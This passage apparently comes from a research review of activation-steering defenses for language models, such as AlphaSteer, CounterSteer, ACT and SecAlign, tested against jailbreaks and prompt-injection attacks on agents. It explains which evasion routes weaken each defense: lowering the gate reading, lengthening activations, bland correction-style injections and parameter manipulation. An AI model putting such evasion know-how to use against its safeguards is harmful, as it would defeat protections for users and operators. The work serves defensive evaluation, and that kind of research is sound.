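Sheng and colleagues, who developed AlphaSteer, tested it adaptively by giving the gradient-based attack GCG full access to the defense. They ran the attack for 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B with no defense, with a constant refusal vector, and with AlphaSteer. The table compares the defense success rates with those for standard GCG prompts. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the attacker's target response at the end of the search.

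| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Standard GCG | White-box GCG | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58% | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Constant refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% | 1.78 |

The constant vector's result shows that the attack has some power. If Sheng and colleagues used the same strength in both tests, the vector lost about 20 points when the attack was optimized against it, while AlphaSteer lost only 1.5. AlphaSteer also refuses far fewer harmless requests.

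But 200 steps were probably too few, since the attack failed on more than half the requests even without a defense. If the loss is the usual average per token, a value of 1.28 means that the undefended model typically gave each target token a probability of about 28%. A search that had converged should do much better on an undefended model. Sheng and colleagues report no restarts and no check for convergence. The test therefore shows that AlphaSteer slows a short search, but a longer one might still succeed.

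An attacker can weaken AlphaSteer's steering by lowering the reading u·h. Standard GCG optimizes only for the likelihood of the target response, so it selects for a lower reading only when the response also becomes more likely. An objective that directly rewarded low readings would test this weakness better.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the result to the more complex geometry that GCG has to overcome under AlphaSteer. This explanation is not very convincing, because the steering rule is linear and always pushes along the same direction at a given layer. Another possible explanation is that GCG produces gibberish, which may have large components in the directions that benign prompts hardly use, causing AlphaSteer to push harder. If so, AlphaSteer would steer a fluent attack less strongly than it steered GCG's.

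A separate experiment suggests that AlphaSteer's safety margin can be thin. It used four variants of FlipAttack, a fixed attack that scrambles the order of characters or words. The undefended Llama stopped no attacks from three of the variants. With AlphaSteer, it stopped 84% to 100% of them at the normal strength of λ = 0.5, but only 0% to 15% at λ = 0.4. It stopped nearly all attacks from the fourth variant at both strengths. The push is λ times the reading times r, so a prompt that lowered every reading by a fifth would have roughly the same effect as lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4. An attacker using the three harder variants may therefore not need to bring the reading near zero.

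### A constant push with no gate

CounterSteer steers every token of every tool result, whether or not the text contains an injection, so it does not depend on a reading that an attacker could lower. A tool result is the text that an agent gets from an email, a web page or another outside source. CounterSteer can target this text because the software that runs the agent knows which tokens came from a tool. A jailbreak arrives in the user's own message, so the equivalent defense would have to steer every user request.

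To find the direction d, Russinovich compares cases in which the model followed an embedded instruction with cases in which it resisted, and subtracts the average activations. The defense then applies

h' = |h| · (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

where σ is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along d, and α is a dose that the developer chooses for each model. Multiplying by |h| restores the activation's original length, so the edit only turns it.

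Before using a direction, Russinovich checks that subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and that adding it makes the model follow more. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. This check matters because a direction can detect attacks without affecting whether the model follows them. One candidate direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%.

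The adaptive test used AutoDojo, which rewrites an injection up to six times based on the defended agent's behavior. The table compares AutoDojo's success rate with that of fixed injections from the AgentDojo benchmark. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are classifiers that delete suspicious tool output. AGRI detects injections with a probe, then inserts a warning into the model's reasoning. The last column shows the share of ordinary task performance that each defense preserved, first for gpt-oss-20b and then for Qwen3 30B.

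| Defense | gpt-oss-20b, fixed | gpt-oss-20b, adaptive | Qwen3 30B, fixed | Qwen3 30B, adaptive | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 48.9% | 73.0% | – |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 67.0% | 100%, 100% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 0.6% | 36.0% | 58%, 63% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 41.1% | 78%, 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 18.8% | 91%, 94% |

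CounterSteer cut the adaptive attacker's success to about a quarter on both models while keeping over 90% of ordinary performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker's success fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Russinovich did not run adaptive tests on the study's other two models, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 4.5 Air.

Optimization explains little of the difference between the fixed and adaptive columns. AutoDojo counts an attack as successful if any of its versions works, including the four texts it starts from. On gpt-oss-20b, its success rate against CounterSteer was 14.7% with the starting texts alone and 17.5% after optimization. On Qwen3 30B, its success rate against PIGuard was 33.2% with the starting texts and 36.0% after optimization. PIGuard had let through only 0.6% of the fixed injections, so a different set of wordings was enough to get past it much more often. CounterSteer may resist optimization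 well, or six rewrites may be too few to tell.

AGRI's high figure under adaptive attack on Qwen3 30B overstates how easily its gate can be evaded. Russinovich found that AGRI's probe often detected the injection, but the model followed it anyway after reading the warning.

Many of the attacks that still succeed against CounterSteer contain no instruction for it to suppress. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to act on a document such as a bill, and the successful injection is a false entry in that document. The attack success rate on these tasks was 46% with gpt-oss-20b.

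### An attacker who has the vector

Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and dose. The attacker ran a gradient search of up to 500 steps through the steered gpt-oss-20b, trying to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.1% to 13%).

This test is better than AlphaSteer's because it allowed more steps and 49 of the 52 searches converged. Its weak point is the check without the defense, where the optimized texts succeeded in 22 cases and the plain injection in 26. The attacker had optimized the texts for the steered model, so they need not work well on the unsteered one, but the comparison gives no evidence that the search adds much to a plain injection. The test also ran only once per case. The result is good evidence that having the vector does not make an attack easy, but weaker evidence that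 no strong attack exists.

A much simpler attacker did better by changing the goal to parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but with a value the attacker supplied, such as a different recipient. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases, without gradients or knowledge of the vector, and at least one wording worked in 13 cases. The same kind of search for tool hijacking succeeded in 3 of 18. Without a defense, parameter manipulation succeeded in all 18.

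CounterSteer lowered the success rate of single attempts from 71% to 30%. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of 24 would succeed in nearly every case, so the five cases where every wording failed must have been harder than the rest. Under a stricter definition of success, which requires the tool call to contain the attacker's exact text, only 1 of the 18 cases counts.

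Some of the most effective wordings were bland. The fitting data consisted mostly of injections that claim authority, and an injection presented as a routine correction seems to depend less on the direction that CounterSteer suppresses. A defense without a gate can therefore miss attacks unlike those in its fitting data. Russinovich found that linear probes on the injected text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, but probes at the point where the model wrote that value could predict it. Steering at that point as well only reduced the number of cases where the attack succeeded from 13 to 11.

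### A measured margin

CounterSteer subtracts a vector of fixed length, so it turns a long activation less than a short one. For example, subtracting a vector of length 50 along d turns an activation perpendicular to d by 26.6 degrees if the activation has length 100, and by 21.8 degrees if it has length 125. Making an activation κ times as long changes its direction as much as dividing the dose by κ would. An attacker could try to exploit this by writing injections that produce unusually long activations.

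Russinovich measured how much longer the activations of injected instructions would have to be to defeat the defense, and how much an attacker could lengthen them. In gpt-oss-20b, a 25% increase would raise the success rate of parameter manipulation on web pages from 9.6% to 59.6%. But across 14 ways of altering the text, the instructions' activations lengthened by at most 0.6%. Some filler tokens had activations up to 17% longer than usual, but the activations of the instructions next to them did not lengthen. When Russinovich ran the altered attacks, they succeeded exactly as often as the originals.

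CounterSteer's margin measures how much weakening it can tolerate. It resembles the gain margin in control engineering, which is how far a loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, although CounterSteer has no feedback loop. Growth of 25% reduces the dose by a fifth. The same reduction in strength removed most of AlphaSteer's protection against three variants of FlipAttack.

The margin is uncertain because 25% was the smallest growth Russinovich tested, and the defense may start to fail well below that. The 14 alterations were also written by hand, and a gradient search might find text that has a larger effect. Still, the experiment estimates how far an attacker can move the quantity that the defense depends on, which most steering studies do not do. The estimate covers only length, since Russinovich did not test text optimized to have a small component along d.

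Steering too weakly can also make an attack more likely to succeed. At a much lower steering strength, parameter manipulation succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 80.8% without steering. A developer who weakens constant steering to preserve usefulness therefore can't assume that some protection remains.

### The cost of steering everything

Steering all tool output reduces performance somewhat even when no attack is present. In the main AgentDojo runs, gpt-oss-20b kept 94.4% of its ordinary performance. This was 85% before Russinovich corrected for special space and dash characters in the model's output, which the benchmark's automatic checks reject. Steering does not change how the model processes text that contains no tool output.

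Steering hurts performance more when the model has to reason closely about the steered text. Russinovich put questions from standard tests inside tool results. The model's score stayed at 91% on grade-school math, but fell from 81% to 70% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 67% to 52% on a measure of instruction following.

Much of the loss in ordinary performance seems to come from the size of the steering vector. In an earlier AgentDojo run that limited the length of the model's turns, CounterSteer lowered ordinary performance by 14.5 points, while two random vectors of the same size lowered it by 22 and 27. A better direction might therefore not reduce the loss much. Using a smaller vector would reduce it, but would also let more attacks through.

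### Comparison with trained defenses

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with two other defenses but didn't use adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers, had average defense success rates of 70% to 87% against the seven standard attacks, lower than AlphaSteer's on all three models. AlphaSteer also preserved more usefulness, but Circuit Breakers may have been poorly configured, since it cut Qwen 2.5 7B's score on grade-school math from 96% to 17%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary refusal training with the same data as AlphaSteer stopped 69% of the attacks.

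The prompt injection study does include an adaptive comparison, between CounterSteer and SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo succeeded 16.0% of the time against SecAlign and 17.5% against CounterSteer, so the two defenses were about equally strong. Both kept at least 90% of ordinary performance. SecAlign did much better against the 24 wordings for parameter manipulation, which succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases, but Russinovich had trained it on the same families of wording, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

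ACT, the activation-based method of Shah and colleagues, is closer to steering. It works on about six tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. It fine-tunes the model so that the activations at these tokens are nearly the same for a disguised harmful request as for the plain version. Because ACT tries to stop the disguise from changing the measurement discussed in the previous section, a steering defense might work better on a model trained this way, but that would need testing.

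In the jailbreak tests, the trained attacker succeeded almost every time against the five undefended models and almost never against three of the models with ACT. BCT also helped, but less reliably. This is strong evidence of a kind AdaSteer lacks, because the attacker learned from the defended model's responses and succeeded without the defense. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient attacks, which they acknowledge might defeat both methods.

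Averaging the difference in activations between the ACT-trained and original Qwen3 8B models produced a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations made it refuse most jailbreaks. At moderate strength the vector caused almost no false refusals, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of benign prompts. Adding a constant vector can evidently reproduce much of the training's protection against fixed jailbreaks, but it is unknown whether it also reproduces the resistance to adaptive attacks.

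### Which comparisons are missing

The next table lists results for attacks that adapt to the defended model. The attackers, models and definitions of success differ across rows, so only rows with the same attack and model can be compared directly.

| Kind of defense | Defense and model | Attack | Success without defense | Success with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent | ASTRA, MiniGPT-4 | optimized images | 45–54% | 14–25% |
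| Input-dependent | ASTRA, Qwen2-VL | optimized images | 67–76% | 58–69% |
| Input-dependent | BarrierSteer, Llama 2 7B | optimized jailbreak | 72% | 2% |
| Input-dependent | BarrierSteer, Gemma 2 9B | optimized jailbreak | 70% | 53% |
| Input-dependent | AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | GCG, 200 steps | 42.5% | 4.5% |
| Constant | refusal vector, Llama 3.1 8B | GCG, 200 steps | 42.5% | 20.5% |
| Constant | CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo | 67% | 17.5% |
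| Trained | SecAlign, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo | 67% | 16% |
| Trained | ACT, gpt-oss-20b | trained injection attacker | nearly 100% | 37% |
| Trained | BCT, gpt-oss-20b | trained injection attacker | nearly 100% | 57% |

The same input-dependent defense can be strong on one model and nearly useless on another, so the kind of defense alone predicts little. AlphaSteer's 200-step test is the table's only direct comparison of input-dependent and constant steering, and input-dependent steering did better. Russinovich mentions a pilot on prompt injection in which AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector, but gives no figures.

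The largest gap is that the AdaSteer, CAST and activation capping papers report no attacks optimized against their defenses. There also seems to be no test that compares an input-dependent jailbreak defense with a trained one against the same adaptive attacker. Shah and colleagues' attackers would suit such a test well because they need only a model's responses and already break undefended models. A researcher could separate the effect of training from that of steering by running these attackers against ACT itself, against the constant vector recovered from it, and against a version of that vector whose strength depends on the input. The comparison would be fair only if all three defenses refused the same share of harmless requests and every attacker got the same number of attempts.
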